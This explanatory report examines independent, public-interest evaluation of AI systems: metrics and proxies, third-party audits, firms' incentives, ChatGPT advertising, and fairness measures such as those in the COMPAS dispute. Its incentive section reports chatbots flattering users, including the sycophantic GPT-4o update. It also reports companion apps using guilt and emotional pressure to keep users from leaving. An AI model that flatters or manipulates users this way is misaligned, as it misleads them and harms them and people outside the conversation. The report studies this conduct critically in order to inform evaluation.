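# Independent Evaluation of AI Systems Against Public-Interest Metrics

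## What is independent evaluation in the public interest?

Independent evaluation of AI in the public interest means testing AI systems from outside the firms that build them, using measures that reflect what matters to users or to society. University researchers do much of this work, alongside journalists, charities and public agencies. They have tested software that screens job applicants, systems that rank social media posts and advertisements, and, more recently, chatbots. Firms also test their own products, usually earlier and with far better access, but they choose their own measures, and that choice can determine the result.

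In a hypothetical case, a firm splits 2,000 users at random into two equal groups, gives one group an updated chatbot and leaves the other on the old version. The next day, 460 people return to the new version and 400 to the old. The firm releases the update because it is a 15% improvement by that measure. A university team asks the same 2,000 people, at the start and again after a month, how lonely they feel. By this measure the update did harm, because 250 people on the new version feel less lonely than when they began, compared with 300 on the old one.

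Both counts are accurate, but they measure different things. Someone who talks to the new version every night and stops ringing friends adds to the firm's count but probably not to the university's. Someone who rehearsed a difficult phone call with the old version, made the call and then lost interest in the chatbot probably adds to the university's count but not to the firm's. A different update might have raised both numbers, but nobody would know without collecting both.

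### Metrics, proxies, benchmarks and audits

A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number or grade. Examples are the share of users who return the next day and the share who feel less lonely after a month. The loneliness measure is also a public-interest metric because somebody chose it for what matters to users or society, whether or not it matters to the firm's revenue. The term describes only why a metric was chosen, so a public-interest metric can still be a poor measure.

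Most metrics rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Whether a user returns the next day may stand in for satisfaction, and questionnaire answers for loneliness, though people misremember or give the answer they think the researcher wants. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures what it is named after. In hiring research, for example, researchers who send employers fictitious applications usually count invitations to interview, known as callbacks, as a proxy for job offers. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in employment, only 13 of which looked at job offers. Those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback, which counting callbacks alone would miss.

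Proxies also become less informative when they become targets, because people work on the metric and neglect the outcome behind it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and it applies to outsiders' metrics too. In *Assessing AI*, a survey of evaluation methods written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, Bogen (2025) warns that optimising a badly scoped metric can draw effort away from the root of a problem until the number means little.

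*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluation as the systematic assessment of a model's behaviour in context, and a benchmark as a standardised package of data, tasks and metrics that makes evaluations comparable across models and over time. Evaluators who rely on the same benchmark can all miss what it doesn't measure. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It therefore missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

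An audit is a structured test of a system or firm against stated criteria, though Vecchione and colleagues observe that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Readers therefore learn very little from a press release saying that a product "passed an audit" unless they know the criteria and who chose them.

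### Who counts as a third party

Auditors usually classify their work by "party". In a first-party audit, a firm examines its own product. Definitions of the other two terms differ. Raji and colleagues use "second party" for a contractual counterparty, such as a city government checking a system it is buying, and "third party" for an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) instead counts the developer's own contractors, including the big consultancies, as second parties and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer. When Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar, the audit was third-party by Raji and colleagues' definition but second-party by the 2024 paper's.

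A third-party evaluator is best understood as neither the firm nor a contractor working under its direction. Four tests distinguish most third-party evaluators from other evaluators.

| | Who chooses the question? | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First party (the firm's own staff) | The firm | The firm | The firm, often in full | The firm |
| Second party (a contractor, or a customer's auditor) | The firm or customer, by contract | The firm or customer | The firm, on contract terms | Whoever the contract names |
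| Third party (an evaluator outside the firm's direction) | The evaluator | A university, charity, public funder or newsroom | Nobody, if the product is public; otherwise the firm, a regulator or a court | The evaluator |

Real cases often fit more than one row. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software. HireVue, which sells assessments built on video interviews, retained the auditing company ORCAA. HireVue published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it, and the report did not disclose how far HireVue had influenced the wording of the findings. The hiring firm pymetrics worked with academics, who published their contract, audit protocol and budget. Pymetrics paid their university through a research grant before the results were in, and the contract barred the firm from editing or holding back findings except to protect proprietary information. The academics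 were nearly as free to publish as a third party would be, but they were working with the company's money, and other scholars criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest. In both audits, the evaluators were also checking the company's own claims about bias.

Relying on others for model access can compromise an evaluator's independence even if it is free to write what it likes. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define independent evaluation by the evaluator's freedom to choose methods, interpret results and communicate them without undue influence, whether from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power, model access and funds. They add that an evaluator must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

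Adan and colleagues' leading example is a 2025 exercise in which government AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and are listed as co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself. Control over the question can therefore be split, with one evaluator writing the test items and another deciding what counts as harm and which metrics and scoring tools to use. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues judged that evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partially independent. They worked from public documents and a small sample, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is plausible because an evaluator that could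 soon lose access to a model has a reason to soften its criticism.

First-party testing still has advantages. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected public comments on AI accountability and concluded that firms' internal evaluations were more mature than outside ones and benefited from better access to the relevant material. Some industry commenters argued that forcing firms to publish internal tests would make the tests less thorough. But NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, partly because firms may go easier on themselves than outsiders would. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and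 they grade themselves".

### Checking a claim and choosing the criteria

An evaluator can pass all four tests without questioning the firm's choice of metric. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes claim validation, which checks whether a system performs as the firm claims, from evaluation against criteria that do not depend on the firm's claims. If the invented chatbot firm announces that its update raises next-day return by 15%, an honest auditor can confirm the figure without learning anything about users' loneliness. Evaluation in the public interest becomes a distinct activity when someone other than the firm decides what the system should be good at.

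Claim validation has advantages. It lends itself to yes-or-no findings, and US consumer protection law already provides remedies against false commercial claims. It also suits firms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes third-party assessments mainly as a way to confirm evaluations or claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards, though it acknowledges that they can add independent methods and outside expertise.

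Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that auditors should be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". Their proposal covers only part of the public interest because it concerns safety and security at the leading AI companies, though the risks they list include emotional dependence on AI.

A true claim can also distract from a more important question. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, advertised "100%" accuracy across demographic groups, citing a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that accuracy was irrelevant to the legal actions over how the company had obtained its face data. They make a related point about policing software, whose makers naturally focus on the police who use it. The people subject to the software's predictions are not customers, so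 measures of customer satisfaction leave them out.

Reuel and colleagues compared how thoroughly developers and third parties report evaluations. They scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties, on seven topics including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of content moderators. Scores ranged from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand and interpret the result). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

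Some of that gap probably comes from the sampling. The researchers searched for outside studies topic by topic, so every study they found covered its topic, whereas a developer's release report scored zero on any topic it left out. The scores also measure detail rather than the quality of the evaluations. The omissions are still informative. One developer told the researchers that such evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

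Criteria chosen by someone other than the firm can still be wrong. NTIA notes that what counts as wrongful discrimination is a normative question that depends on the law and norms of the field. Fairness alone has several competing formulas.

### Three kinds of system, and what an outsider can see

Decision systems make or inform decisions about people, such as whom to interview, which tenant to accept, or which defendant to release before trial. The natural public-interest questions are whether the system is accurate and whether it treats groups equally. Feeds and advertising systems choose which posts, videos or ads each person sees, so their effects build up over thousands of small choices and differ between users. Chatbots generate each answer anew, and the effect that matters may come from a conversation lasting weeks. A metric designed for one of these types of system will rarely suit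 another.

What an evaluator can learn also depends on access. Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. Anyone with a chatbot account has it in a rough form. Researchers prefer an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, because a script can then run thousands of tests. White-box access is the ability to inspect a model's internal workings as well as its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also includes access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is a partial view of the internals. The same paper uses "outside-the-box" access for information about how a firm built and deployed the system, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results.

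*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. An evaluator can ask a model the same question many times with one word changed, which would be impractical with a human decision-maker such as a landlord. Casper and colleagues stress that a system's outputs can satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. For many decision systems and feeds, though, outsiders lack even proper black-box access. A rejected applicant sees only one output, and a researcher cannot submit a list of posts to a social media platform to see how it ranks them.

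### From housing tests to online platforms

The method is older than the AI systems it is now used to test. In the 1940s and 1950s, before US statutes protected civil rights, civic groups and researchers gathered evidence of discrimination to persuade institutions to change. Vecchione and colleagues describe community "self-surveys", in which researchers trained residents to collect the data, and groups that sometimes met the organisations they had tested to discuss the results. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits with paired testers. Two people, matched as closely as possible except for race, enquired about the same home, and researchers compared how they were treated. The audits documented widespread discrimination against Black renters and buyers and influenced federal policy.

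Two people never differ in only one respect, however, and testers who expect discrimination may subtly provoke it. Researchers therefore increasingly sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha" and compared the responses. In one well-known study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each. Such experiments deceive employers and waste their time, but scholars have accepted this because the evidence is hard to get any other way. Another drawback is that the communities that had once helped to design the studies mostly dropped out of them.

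Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying the audit method to internet platforms. They opened with SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960 and later offered to travel agents. Airline staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and the company adjusted the ranking to favour its own flights, including some that were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Its president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 regulators required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

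Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms. No programmer writes a line of code labelled "discriminate", and a ranking may misbehave only in combination with particular data. They called for "public interest scrutiny" of algorithms, including conduct that breaks no law, and set out five designs:

- a code audit, in which researchers read the algorithm itself
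- a noninvasive user audit, in which ordinary users report or share what a platform showed them
- a scraping audit, in which a script sends repeated queries and stores the results
- a sock puppet audit, in which programs pose as users, so that researchers can vary one trait at a time
- a crowdsourced audit, in which researchers recruit real people to act as the testers

They thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly for legal reasons. They also recognised that the politics would differ from those of housing research. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, and no single landlord mattered much. An audit of web search is in practice an audit of Google, and a large firm can be expected to resist when it is the only subject of a study. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a later overview that Sandvig co-wrote, emphasises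 that the content algorithms select is also always changing. One response has been to record what users see. For its Citizen Browser project, the US news organisation The Markup recruited a panel of people to install a custom browser that collected data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts. This gave the reporters data from real people's feeds, but without experimental control.

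## When do firms' incentives diverge from the public interest?

Most improvements to a product help both the firm and its users. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is more useful, and more people will pay for it. Conflicts arise over particular decisions, often small ones the firm faces after it has made the easy improvements.

Suppose the chatbot firm makes four changes. After each one, it records its monthly revenue, and the university team asks 1,000 users whether they feel less lonely than a month earlier. The numbers in the table are invented.

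| Version | Monthly revenue | Users per 1,000 who feel less lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $100,000 | 300 |
| Fewer factual errors | $130,000 | 340 |
| Faster replies | $150,000 | 360 |
| Memory of past conversations | $165,000 | 375 |
| A plea to stay when the user says goodbye | $172,000 | 345 |

The last change earned the firm $7,000 a month, but 30 fewer users in every 1,000 felt less lonely. A firm that watches only revenue will keep that change. An evaluator will notice the harm only by testing the change separately, because comparing just the original and final versions suggests that the pursuit of revenue served users well. Between those two versions, revenue rose by 72%, and 45 more users in every 1,000 felt less lonely.

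The outcome also depends on the alternatives. Suppose the firm could instead use its last step to suggest local clubs to lonely users, bringing revenue to $168,000 and the number of less lonely users to 400. The firm would still choose the plea, because it brings in $4,000 more a month. A few cancelled subscriptions would reverse that choice, so a conflict of interest can do a lot of harm even when a small loss of revenue could correct it.

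Several mechanisms can lead a firm to a step like the last one, and more than one can operate at once.

### Costs that fall on people who are not customers

A firm will usually fix a fault if its customers would pay more for the fix than it costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company sells employers software for screening job applicants, and the software wrongly rejects 200 qualified people a year. Correcting the fault would cost $50,000. The employers lose little from these mistakes because the next applicant is usually almost as good, so together they would pay only $10,000 more for a corrected version. The rejected applicants might value the correction at thousands of dollars each, but they have no part in the sale and most never learn of the mistake, so the company leaves the fault in place. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a sale an externality.

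People subject to policing software are in the same position, as are some people who have never used the product. When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend and becomes convinced that the friend is to blame, part of the harm falls on the friend. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that the risks of the most advanced AI systems fall partly on outsiders who have little ability to examine or contest them. The mechanism is weakest when the same person chooses the product, pays for it and experiences the results, like a subscriber who uses a chatbot to learn Spanish.

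### Effort follows the measure

A firm can also neglect something it sincerely wants. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why, using a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. One example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in order to teach the narrow skills on the test.

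In a simple version of the model, an employee divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer pays a flat wage plus a bonus of α₁ for each unit of measured output on the first task and α₂ on the second. The employee chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the cost of the effort to the employee, which depends only on the total. An hour on either task is equally tiring, so the employee spends it wherever the bonus is higher. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any bonus on the first task draws effort away from the second. If the employer can measure the second task only roughly, a bonus on it makes the employee's pay depend partly on luck, and a cautious employee will want compensation for the risk.

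Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be on any other task that competes for the same time. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, even when the employer can measure one task well. Another remedy is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another.

The model fits a product team whose bonuses depend on how many users return the next day. Loneliness changes slowly and has many causes besides the chatbot, so the team earns nothing for working on it. The firm's directors may care about loneliness and still end up with a product designed without regard to it. Splitting the job would mean making staff who are not judged by engagement responsible for users' well-being, or leaving that work to outsiders.

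Training a chatbot can create the same problem even when no employee is tempted. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that was strikingly sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on a Friday and began restoring the previous version the following Monday.

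OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

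Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they had only their impression to weigh against the favourable results, because OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The company released the model. It later described this as the wrong call and promised to block future launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

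This explanation comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check how much the thumbs-up data contributed. It is credible mainly because it is unflattering to the company. OpenAI had already admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Impulses and considered wishes

A firm can have a perfect record of what users do and still misjudge what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of crisps, and the host refills it, assuming that the guest loves crisps. But the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

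The model divides each user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive, and "system 2" is forward-looking and has the preferences that the model treats as what the user really wants. The user reads a series of posts. If a post appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 benefits from each post until it has had enough, but every post takes time the user could have spent elsewhere.

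Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user wants to read ten posts on average, each worth 2 points to system 2, and that reading any post takes time worth 1 point. If each post has a 50% chance of appealing to system 1, the user reads one unwanted post on average before managing to leave. The session lasts 11 posts and is worth 20 − 11 = 9 points. If the platform finds more gripping posts and the chance rises to 80%, the session lasts 14 posts and is worth 6 points. At 90% it lasts 19 posts and is worth 1 point. At 95% it would last 29 posts and be worth −9 points, so system 2, foreseeing this, stops visiting, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The platform's session-length metric would have improved at every step until the user quit.

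Sessions can also get longer because the posts are better, so we can't tell from session length alone whether the user is better off. If the platform had instead found better posts, so that the user wanted to read 18, and kept the chance of an impulsive click at 50%, the session would again last 19 posts on average, but it would be worth 17 points instead of 1.

The platform in this model aims only to make users happy, but it goes wrong because it infers their preferences from their behaviour. Changing a firm's incentives would therefore not be enough by itself. The firm would also need other evidence, such as users' answers when asked afterwards whether they were glad of the time they had spent. Some audits of engagement-ranked feeds now ask users this.

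Chatbot users also seem to like some things that are bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

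The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Two experiments with imagined conflicts found larger effects on people's judgements, and participants were still influenced when told that the advice came from an AI. A firm that relied on users' ratings would have chosen the version that made them less willing to repair a relationship with someone who was neither a customer nor part of the conversation.

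According to an earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some participants may therefore have simply disliked the critical chatbot. The researchers had no neutral version, partly because participants often read neutral answers as approval. They also deliberately used ambiguous real conflicts, so some of the people who declined to apologise may have been right. And a stated intention after one conversation is weak evidence of what people do over months. Still, the experiments show that users can give higher ratings to advice that makes them more sure of themselves without making them more likely to be right.

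Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, provide evidence of engagement that users don't enjoy. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when users say goodbye. GPT-4o posed as a user on six popular apps, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure. Some made the user feel guilty, some tempted the user with a secret or a selfie, and some described physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, had none. It focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, whose legal form commits it to a social purpose as well as profit.

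Flourish's result suggests that a firm's purpose affects what its chatbot does, but one app is not enough to establish this. The replies also don't show whether anyone at the other firms wrote or wanted them. Character.ai's users, for example, create most of its characters.

To test whether the messages hold people's attention, the researchers asked 1,161 adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. After an ordinary goodbye from the chatbot, participants sent 0.23 further messages on average and left within 16 seconds. When it replied that it wanted "to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Four other replies, which were more aggressive, also kept people longer, though by less. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained much of the extra writing. Enjoyment explained none of the increases.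 The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after the farewell, and in about three-quarters of them the participant said again that they were leaving.

The extra time was short. Participants said goodbye because the researchers had told them to, so some may have been happy to stay. But a dashboard that counts messages would record angry and delighted replies alike as successes.

### Finding and publishing one's own faults

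Testing for a fault costs money and may delay a launch. If the test finds one, the firm must either fix it or knowingly sell a harmful product. Publishing the result is worse for the firm. Suppose two companies sell equally sycophantic chatbots, but only one tests for sycophancy and publishes the results. Customers and journalists then have evidence against that company and none against its rival, whose engineers can learn from the published tests for free. Each company therefore does better by waiting for the other to go first.

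This is probably one reason for the omissions that Reuel and colleagues found in developers' reports. Brundage and colleagues also note that readers of published results usually can't tell whether a firm has softened or withheld negative findings. They cite the poor record of other industries in which companies evaluated their own work.

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is unusually frank, but the company published it after the public had already noticed the problem, when staying silent would have hurt it. Before the launch, OpenAI was researching related issues, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made that work part of its release process. Nothing in its account suggests that it deliberately avoided the question, and a busy firm can easily put off a test that will, at best, find no problem.

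Outside evaluators have the opposite incentive. They may exaggerate faults, because finding a serious one makes for a better paper than finding nothing. Their errors are easier to correct if they publish their methods and the firm is free to reply.

### Advertising and the value of another message

A firm that sells only flat-rate subscriptions pays for the computing power behind every message and earns nothing directly from an extra one. It wants users to renew, but it has no particular reason to want long conversations. Advertising gives a firm a reason to encourage more use, because each additional conversation is another chance to show an ad. It also makes advertisers the paying customers, so users are only partly involved in the sale.

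OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026 to users of ChatGPT's free version and its cheap "Go" subscription. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that in early December OpenAI's finance chief put the ad business at $3 billion a year, a figure extrapolated from sales around Cyber Monday. The pre-holiday rate was $2 billion. OpenAI has projected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so ads are still a small but fast-growing part of its income.

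OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that writes the reply and another that chooses ads from candidates that a language model nominates after reading the conversation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* notes that the company's privacy claims are stated principles "rather than audited facts".

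Even if OpenAI keeps its promise that advertisers will not influence answers, advertising could affect what users read. The promise still allows the company to train future models to give answers that bring people back more often, without any advertiser being involved. An evaluator who looked only for biased product recommendations would miss this. A better test would compare successive versions of the model, or its responses to ad-supported and paying users, on measures such as sycophancy and how readily the chatbot lets a conversation end.

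The product is also changing quickly. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March and now accepted some ads in health and finance, where bad advice can be especially harmful. Battelle points out that the company has reserved the right to add new "formats, objectives and buying models". Outside researchers have begun to examine the system, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) analyzes at large scale who sees ads on the free and low-cost versions.

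Advertising also benefits the public. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) argues that ads help pay for a free service with more than a billion weekly users, many of whom could not afford a subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, people who dislike the ads can avoid them by paying for a more expensive plan or by accepting fewer messages a day on the free version.

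### When care pays

Reputation, liability, business customers and the wish to keep users for years all push firms towards fairness and care, but each works much better in some conditions than in others. The argument against worrying much about diverging incentives is that these pressures make harmful products lose money. In the invented example, the plea was worth only $4,000 a month more to the firm than the local clubs, and an angry newspaper article could cost it more than that.

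Firms have the strongest reputational incentive to fix a fault when ordinary users can see it themselves. The GPT-4o update reached a very large number of people at once, and many recognised the flattery in their own conversations. OpenAI started changing the model's instructions within two days of completing the release. A biased hiring tool can stay in use much longer because each rejected applicant sees only their own result, so the firm's reputation is at risk only if someone collects many applicants' results and compares them.

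Liability matters most when there is an identifiable victim, a serious injury and a record connecting it to the product. Chatbots keep transcripts, and De Freitas and colleagues note that the companion apps Character.ai and Chai have already faced legal disputes. Fear of such cases may partly explain why leading chatbots have recently become better at responding to users in crisis. Liability does much less to deter a firm from offering an app that makes a million people slightly lonelier, because no single user is harmed enough to sue.

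Business customers can be demanding when a system's faults could hurt them. An employer that might face a discrimination claim has a reason to ask for evidence before it buys screening software, which helps to explain why HireVue and pymetrics both paid for audits. Brundage and colleagues want insurers and government purchasers to put similar pressure on the leading AI companies, for example by making audits a condition of public contracts. A consumer with a free account has almost no power to make such demands. Even a careful business customer mainly protects itself, so it may overlook harms that nobody would blame on it.

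Long-term retention is the most general of the four forces, since a firm that makes its users miserable should eventually lose them. Competition can strengthen it. In December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red" and postponed advertising so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT. After the sycophancy episode, the company also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Retention pressure works if users notice that a product is bad for them and can easily leave. It works poorly for sycophancy, since many participants in Cheng and colleagues' study described the flattering chatbot as objective or honest. And if Kleinberg and colleagues are right, engagement may keep rising until users quit, so a firm that tracks only engagement gets no warning.

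De Freitas and colleagues tested whether a companion app's farewell messages would drive customers away. They showed 1,137 people one of the farewell messages from a fictional app and asked, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it. A neutral goodbye scored 46. A chatbot that grabbed the user's arm scored 74, and one that begged the user not to leave scored 70. The teaser about "one more thing" scored 43, which was not statistically different from the neutral goodbye, and it did not make people more inclined to criticise the app or to think that the company deserved to be sued. In the earlier experiment, it had also kept people talking longest. These were reactions to a single imagined exchange, and real users might tire of the teaser with repetition. But on this evidence, a company that tested every message and tracked cancellations as well as engagement would drop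 the arm-grabbing and the begging and keep the teaser.

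## How can fairness, equality and well-being be measured, and who decides?

To judge a product by a quality such as fairness rather than by engagement, an evaluator must define that quality in a way that can be calculated. There are several reasonable definitions, and a product can do well on one and badly on another. Choosing between them takes technical knowledge, but it also means deciding whose interests matter most.

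### Three formulas for fairness

Consider a tool that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime if a court releases them, and labels each one high or low risk. Let Y = 1 for a person who goes on to reoffend and Y = 0 for one who does not, and let H = 1 for a high-risk label and H = 0 for a low-risk one. Researchers often compare two groups, A and B, by these criteria:

- Demographic parity requires the tool to label the same share of each group high risk: P(H = 1 | A) = P(H = 1 | B).
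- Equal error rates require both kinds of mistake to be equally common in A and B. The false-positive rate, P(H = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of people labelled high risk among those who would not reoffend. The miss rate, P(H = 0 | Y = 1), is the share labelled low risk among those who would.
- Equal predictive value requires a high-risk label to be right equally often in each group: P(Y = 1 | H = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | H = 1, B).

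A judge reading a high-risk label wants to know its predictive value, which is how often such labels are right. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false-positive rate. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and university admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

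Chouldechova also showed that equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict whenever the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who reoffend. If p is a group's base rate, PPV the predictive value, FPR the false-positive rate and FNR the miss rate (also called the false-negative rate), then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR)pN of them high-risk. For each correct high-risk label there are, on average, (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong high-risk labels is (1 − FNR)pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate.

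Suppose a tool has the same predictive value and miss rate in two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

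People in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get the high-risk label as those in group B, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. Every way of closing this gap has a drawback. Raising group B's false-positive rate to 20% would produce 160 false alarms in that group, and only half the people labelled high risk there would reoffend. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping the predictive value at 80% would catch only 100 of its 500 reoffenders. Demographic parity at group A's level would require labelling 500 people in group B high risk, of whom at least 300 would not reoffend.

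A more accurate tool would narrow the gap by making fewer mistakes in both groups. But the gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes.

### The dispute over COMPAS

US courts have had to deal with this conflict. COMPAS, a risk score sold by Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They classed both medium and high scores as "higher risk". The table is calculated from their published counts.

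| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates: Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have had a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the score had roughly equal predictive value for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, and Chouldechova's formula explains why. If both groups had shared the overall predictive value of 61% and the overall miss rate of 37%, the formula would still have given false-positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone accounts for about 16 points of the 21-point gap in false-positive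 rates.

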